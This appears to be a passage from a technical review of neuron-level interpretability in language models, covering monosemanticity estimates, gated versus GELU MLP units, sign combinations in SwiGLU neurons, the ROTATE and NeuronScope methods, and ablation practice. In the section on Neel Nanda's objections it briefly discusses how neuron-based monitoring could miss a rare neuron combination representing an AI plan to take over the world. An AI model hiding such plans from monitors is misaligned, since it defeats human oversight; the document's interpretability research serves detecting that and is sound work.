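Their companion note, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether such readings are useful. They chose neurons in open-weight models by what made each neuron fire and what it contributed, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Choosing neurons by their apparent meaning should not have worked this well if they were arbitrary mixtures.

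### Neel Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's essay interesting but less important than its admirers did. He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

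The "do it yourself" neuron responds to both a string of letters and a phrase about home repairs. The combination isn't arbitrary, because the neuron's history explains it. But someone who sees the neuron fire still doesn't know which of the two the model has detected. So the neuron could count as having one function if the question is how it came about, but two if the question is what its activation means.

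Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how many weak activations the rater considers and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are the same. Weak activations tend to add related subjects. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures if only strong activations counted. That is a weaker standard than having one job, because a neuron with three related jobs would meet it.

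Cammarata cares less about the exact score than about why several things share a neuron. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is to explain how networks learn, but less satisfying if the aim is to monitor a model by watching its neurons, because related meanings can still differ in ways that matter. The prediction tests by Tigges and colleagues answer more of the objection, because a vague description would do badly at simulating a neuron's activations, however coherent the rater found it.

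Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In Nanda's example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might also help to represent a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A description of each neuron could be accurate for nearly all its strong firings and still omit what the two represent together.

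Nobody has a full answer to this. Grouping firings by circuit could reveal such a combination if it occurred in the texts that researchers examined, but a rare and dangerous one might not appear in them. According to Tigges and colleagues, the strongest firings are the easiest to describe, so the weaker ones are less well understood. The raters in Anthropic's SoLU experiment also had less insight into weaker firings.

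*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) links a concept to a range of a neuron's activations rather than to the whole neuron. Intervening only within that range changed the target concept with much less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance than masking the whole neuron. If each neuron represented only one concept at every activation strength, restricting the range should have made less difference. A neuron can therefore be readable at its strongest activations even if masking it also affects other concepts.

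### Gating, scale and the ratings

At first sight, the figures of 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B suggest that gated neurons are easier to read than ungated ones. But the two models differ in much more than their activation functions:

| | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP unit | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Release year | 2019 | 2025 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 33 billion |
| MLP neurons | 307,200 | 1,638,400 |
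| Training data | About 40 GB of web text | About 36 trillion tokens |
| What the estimate counts | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Share with one main job | About 70% | About 90% |

The last difference, counting poles separately rather than whole neurons, could account for much of the gap. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Those two jobs may differ, so fewer than 81% of neurons would have a single job overall. Counting poles separately would probably matter less for a GELU neuron, because its negative outputs are always small.

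Model size is another likely cause. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. In vision models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. A small model's neurons might therefore be just as orderly as a large model's but harder to name.

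Architecture can also affect how interpretable neurons are, even when size and data stay the same. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an image classifier. After ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. That change is far larger than the gap between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, so other architectural differences between these two models could also explain the gap.

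Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have allowed models to represent more features without becoming less sparse. This would be the opposite of what the loosening view predicts, but the small-network experiments gave mixed results for gating, and Arora and colleagues tested no ungated model. Current evidence rules out the strong claim that gating makes neurons unreadable, though gating could still make them slightly more or less readable.

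A fair comparison would train language models that differ only in their MLP units, with the same data, optimiser and normalisation. Comparing GELU with GEGLU would isolate the effect of gating, because both use the same nonlinear function. Comparing ReLU with ReGLU would show whether that effect depends on a sharp threshold, and comparing GEGLU with a bilinear layer would show what the gate's nonlinearity contributes. The gated models would need narrower layers to keep parameter counts equal, as in Shazeer's test.

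Repeating this comparison at several model sizes would separate the effect of gating from that of scale. If GEGLU neurons were clearer than GELU neurons by a similar amount at every size, gating would be the likely cause. If both became clearer with size but the gap between them stayed near zero, gating would explain little of the difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B.

Raters should not know which model a neuron came from, and they should use the same rules and count the same units in every model. With 500 neurons from each of two models and scores around 80%, a gap of five percentage points would be about two standard errors. The comparison would also need several training runs of each model, because neurons within one run are not independent evidence about the architecture.

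Part of this work could use the models that Mirzadeh et al. and Luo et al. have already trained with different activation functions. Rating how readable the neurons in these models are would show whether smooth functions make neurons harder to read. Researchers would still need matched gated and ungated models to measure the effect of gating.

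## What a neuron analysis of a GELU or gated model must measure

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This method suits ReLU neurons, whose outputs are never negative. GELU and gated neurons can also have negative outputs, so an analyst who reads only their large positive activations will miss part of what they do, sometimes including the easiest part to understand.

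### What the negative side contributes

The most direct evidence comes from Kong and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who removed the negative pre-activations of a few neurons in trained models and measured what the models could no longer do.

Kong and colleagues chose "Wasserstein neurons", whose pre-activations have a distribution unusually far from normal. To find them, they ran Wikipedia text through a model, rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and measured the Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. In gated models, they measured only the gate branch.

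For the selected neurons, they replaced each pre-activation z with max(z, 0) before the activation function. This left positive pre-activations unchanged and made the output zero for negative ones, as in a ReLU neuron. In a gated model, the value branch is then multiplied by zero whenever the gate pre-activation is negative.

Clamping the top 2% of neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. All three use SwiGLU. Clamping the same number of random neurons did far less damage. As a second control, Kong and colleagues clamped the neurons with the most regular distributions until perplexity rose as much as it had when they clamped the top 1%. This took about 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

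They then tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Clamping the top 1% caused large drops in accuracy, though smaller ones in Qwen than in the other two models. Neither control caused a large drop.

The pattern reversed on eight tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. In Llama, clamping the regular neurons raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, while clamping the Wasserstein neurons raised it by about 4. The damage to grammar from clamping the Wasserstein neurons is therefore more than a general loss of ability. It was also concentrated on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, with little extra effect on nouns and verbs. Early layers mattered most. Clamping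 only the first four layers of Llama raised the error rate by 20% on TSE sentences with words such as "ever" that need a negative context.

In the second control, clamping 40% of ordinary neurons caused an 11-point loss, so their negative sides matter too, although each contributes little.

In Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, one neuron shows that negative pre-activations can carry information. Kong and colleagues looked for the pairs of similar inputs that this neuron separated most widely, such as the words "for" and "the" in context. In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but by different amounts. GELU preserves some of that difference, turning −0.75 into −0.17 and −3 into −0.004, whereas ReLU would turn both into zero. A list of the neuron's strongest positive activations would not show this difference.

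These experiments show that trained GELU and SiLU models use the negative region, but not that a language model needs it. Models that Mirzadeh and colleagues trained from scratch with ReLU were about as accurate as those with GELU or SiLU, so the ReLU models must handle grammar in some other way. Clamping to zero also removes both the differences between negative outputs and their average, which later layers may rely on as a constant offset. Replacing each negative output with the neuron's average negative output would remove only the differences, separating the two effects.

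A weakly negative gate can still produce a strong activation, because the gate multiplies a value reading that can be large. Some of the outputs that clamping removes may therefore be among a neuron's stronger ones. This could reconcile the clamping result with the modest harm that Tigges and colleagues found from removing a SwiGLU model's weakest activations.

### Classifying gated neurons by their weights

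An analyst can compare the three weight vectors of each neuron in a gated model before running any text through the model. Gerstner and Schütze did this in 2025 for 12 models, ten with SwiGLU and two with GeGLU. They measured the cosine between the directions a neuron reads and the direction it writes, and counted two vectors as similar if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

Because the value and output weights can change sign together, only the cosine between those two vectors has a meaningful sign. For the gate and output weights, only the size of the cosine matters. This gives six classes:

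| Class | Value and output weights | Gate and output weights | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Similar | Strengthens the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens the value direction if the gate direction is present |
| Depletion | Opposite | Similar | Weakens the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens the value direction if the gate direction is present |
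| Proportional change | Unrelated | Similar | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to the value reading |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction that neither branch reads |

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write a direction similar to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Chance can't explain these figures, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, well below the 0.5 similarity cutoff that Gerstner and Schütze call permissive.

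All 12 models have mostly conditional enrichment in their early-middle layers and tend towards depletion in the last few. Earlier work on GPT-2, which uses GELU, found depletion neurons mostly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this difference as a sign that gated models are organised differently and that findings about older models may not carry over. But GPT-2 differs from these models in many other ways, so gating may not be the reason.

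The classes describe what a neuron does when its gate is positive. A weakly negative gate reverses the effect, as in the earlier "review" example. Weights alone don't show how often this happens, so the analyst has to run the model.

### Four combinations of signs

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to do this. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of the gate and value readings. For each sign combination, the tool gives the frequency and shows the 16 texts with the most extreme activations. Collecting the data took about five days on a single GPU, so it is practical for a model of that size.

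Their main example is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector promotes "again". Its gate and value weights both point the opposite way, towards "not again". Since the two are so similar, one would expect their readings to have the same sign most of the time. In fact they usually differ:

| Gate | Value | Share of activations | Effect on "again" | What the strongest examples have in common |
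|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | Suppresses | Next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | Promotes | "Again" is the next word, or a plausible one |
| Positive | Positive | 15.0% together with the row below | Promotes | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Positive | See the row above | Suppresses | No obvious pattern |

The pattern is clearest when both readings are negative. This often happens on "once", as in "once again", where the residual stream already contains some evidence for "again" and the neuron adds more. These activations never exceed 1.58, while those with two positive readings reach 3.48. A list of the largest positive activations would therefore show the texts without a pattern and leave out the ones that explain the neuron.

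Separating a neuron's positive and negative poles, as Cammarata did, would not solve this, because both combinations that promote "again" give positive outputs and so fall in the same pole.

The activations are small because the gate is negative, and SiLU never goes below −0.278. For an activation to reach 1.58, the value reading must have been at least 5.7 in size. The value branch was therefore responding strongly, even though the gate alone would have looked almost closed.

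The 2025 paper describes the same neuron with the signs of its value and output weights reversed. In that version, its readable activations are negative and occur when the gate is negative and the value is positive. The two descriptions are equivalent, but an analyst comparing them could easily think they contradict each other. One way to avoid this is to flip the signs of the value and output weights of any neuron whose gate and value weights have a negative cosine similarity. This rule turns the 2025 description of the "again" neuron into the GLUScope one.

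Some neurons have their clearest function when their activation is large and negative. Gerstner and Schütze describe one that promotes "when" if its activation is negative, which happens if "when" is not yet a likely next word but other words about time are. If its activation is positive, it suppresses "when". They analysed only a handful of neurons in detail, chosen from the last few layers because they were easy to interpret, so it is unclear how many neurons change function with the sign combination as clearly as the "again" neuron does.

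### One SwiGLU neuron, worked through

An invented neuron shows what each measurement leaves out. Its gate is positive in recipes and negative elsewhere. Its value branch is positive for metric units and negative for imperial ones, and its output vector promotes the word "grams". In the table, g and v are the gate and value readings.

| Text | g | SiLU(g) | v | Output | Effect on "grams" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
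| A: recipe in metric units | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | Promotes |
| B: recipe in imperial units | 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | Suppresses |
| C: building plan full of feet and inches | −1 | −0.27 | −6.55 | 1.76 | Promotes |
| D: news story that mentions kilometres | −1 | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | Slightly suppresses |

This neuron's gate detects recipes, and it is on for A and B and nearly off for C and D. An analyst who looked only at the gate would miss that A and B have opposite effects on "grams", and that C has as large an effect as A.

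A and D have opposite effects, and C promotes "grams". From the value alone, we would take this for a metric-units neuron and expect A and D to have the same effect and C to suppress "grams" more than any other text does.

The product gives the right effect for all four texts, but it doesn't show which branch values produced that effect. A and C have the same output, so a list of strong positive activations would mix metric recipes with building plans in feet and inches. A rater would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although each of its branches responds to one simple property.

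The same problem affects probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, here whether the neuron promotes or suppresses "grams". A probe given only the gate can't distinguish A from B or C from D, so it gets at most two of the four texts right. A probe given only the value can't distinguish A from D, so it gets at most three right. A linear probe given both readings also fails, because no straight line through the plane of g and v separates A and C from B and D. The effect depends on whether the two signs agree, which is the XOR problem, so the probe needs either the product as an input or some nonlinearity of its own.

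A probe on the product fails at a different task, identifying recipes, because A and C have the same product. A probe on the gate identifies recipes perfectly. So a failed probe on any one of the three numbers does not show that the neuron ignores the property.

Researchers sometimes record only one branch. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) train language models to report the activations of their own neurons, defined as SiLU(g). This suits their purpose because they need a precise internal number that they can change and check. But even a perfect report of this number for the recipe neuron would be the same for A and B, so it would not show whether the neuron was promoting "grams" or suppressing it.

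Analyzing only one branch is also misleading for the double-checking neurons that Gerstner and Schütze describe. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the gate reads the direction (1, 0) and the value reads (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so both readings are evidence for a concept in that direction. The gate reading is positive on half the plane, but both readings are positive on only a quarter of it. An analyst who looked only at the gate would therefore think the neuron less specific than it is.

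A gated unit therefore often needs more than one label, but it may not need four, because some combinations are rare or produce outputs too small to matter. A reasonable procedure is to first measure each combination's frequency and typical output, then describe the ones that contribute.

### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

Even within one combination of signs, a neuron may respond to several things. Two methods from 2026 start from the neuron and divide it into parts, one method using the neuron's weights and the other using texts.

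The first is ROTATE, which requires running no text through the model (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). It compares one of the neuron's weight vectors with the vectors that the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. If the weight vector matches a few related words strongly and most others hardly at all, the resulting similarity scores have high kurtosis. Neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts tend to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

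ROTATE searches near the weight vector for directions with higher kurtosis. It optimises a reflection that turns the vector towards such a direction, with a penalty for turning it too far. The penalty keeps the result close to the neuron's weight vector, since a reflection can turn a vector into any other of the same length. The method then masks the words that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. The method rotates each neuron's vector separately in the residual stream, so it does not mix neurons.

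In a test of the channels, a language model described each one and wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more on the texts that fitted. In two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, between 46% and 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of SAE features chosen to match the same weights and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

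Removing a channel from the gate weights reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it nearly unchanged on other texts. The test partly guarantees this result, because each text was assigned to the channel that best matched its activations. The corresponding test on output weights, in which the model was asked to put the weight vector into words, avoids this problem. Removing a channel from the output weights cut the frequency of that channel's words by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel slightly raised it.

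Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into full descriptions of 150 Llama neurons, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained an activation. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they activated a neuron, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against descriptions based on the strongest activations. On the strongest activations, they nearly tied with another baseline, which combined top texts with the words closest to the neuron's weights. Descriptions based on the strongest activations evidently explain moderate ones less well.

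ROTATE also misses some behavior in gated models. Its input-side tests use only the gate weights, which Avrahamy and colleagues justify on the grounds that gate activations are mostly positive. Large gate activations must be positive, because SiLU's negative outputs are always small, but as noted earlier, more than half of the gate readings in Llama 7B were negative. ROTATE also produces only one description for each sign of the output, so the "again" neuron's two ways of producing a positive output would share a description.

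The second method, from *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), starts with the texts that activate a neuron most. A language model writes a broad explanation of these texts that keeps every plausible cue. The method then splits this explanation into single conditions, groups those with similar meanings, and rewrites each group's explanation over about five rounds, using how well it predicts the neuron's activations as feedback. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

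Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These averages are not directly comparable to Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles in a larger Qwen3 model have one main job, because Cammarata would count several related uses as one job. Liu and colleagues group explanations by similarity of wording and meaning, so they might count two meanings for the "John" neuron described earlier.

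NeuronScope also starts from the highest activations, so it can only subdivide those. Applied to the "again" neuron, it would probably split the texts that have no obvious pattern and miss the ones about "once again". Running it separately on each combination of signs would fix this but take more computation. ROTATE doesn't depend on a sample of texts, but it works best in middle and later layers, where weights resemble words more closely.

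### Removing a neuron, or only part of it

Ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes, also needs more care in a gated layer. Setting the gate reading, the value reading or their product to zero always gives an output of zero, so none of these tests shows which branch mattered.

To test the gate separately, an analyst can replace SiLU(g) with its average and let the value v vary. For the four texts above, the average is 0.75, so the output becomes 0.75v. Text B then gives −0.75 instead of −1.76, and C gives −4.89 instead of 1.76. If the model's behaviour changes, it depended on how the gate varies across texts, not only on its average.

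To remove the whole neuron while keeping its usual contribution, the analyst should average the product of the two branches rather than average each branch separately. The average output over the four texts is 0.37. Multiplying the average gate activation by the average value, −1.39, gives −1.04, which has the wrong sign. In their circuit experiments on Llama, Arora and colleagues avoided this error by replacing the product with its average.

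The table puts these measurements together with cases from earlier in which neurons are not the best units to study.

| Unit | What to record | Signs to separate | How to ablate | When to prefer another basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Activation | None, since negative inputs give zero | Set the activation to zero or its average | Features are spread over several neurons: try an SAE |
| GELU, SiLU | Pre-activation and activation | Positive, weakly negative and strongly negative pre-activations | As for ReLU; also clamp or average the negative side alone | The layer is almost linear: study its best linear fit |
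| ReGLU | Gate, value and product | The sign of the value when the gate is open | Average the product; average one branch while the other varies | Several neurons have nearly the same gate: study their value readings together |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | Gate, value and product | All four combinations | As for ReGLU; also clamp negative gates to zero | As for ReGLU |
| Bilinear | Both readings and the product | All four combinations, any of which can give a large output | Average the product; average one reading while the other varies | One output direction is of interest: use eigenvectors |
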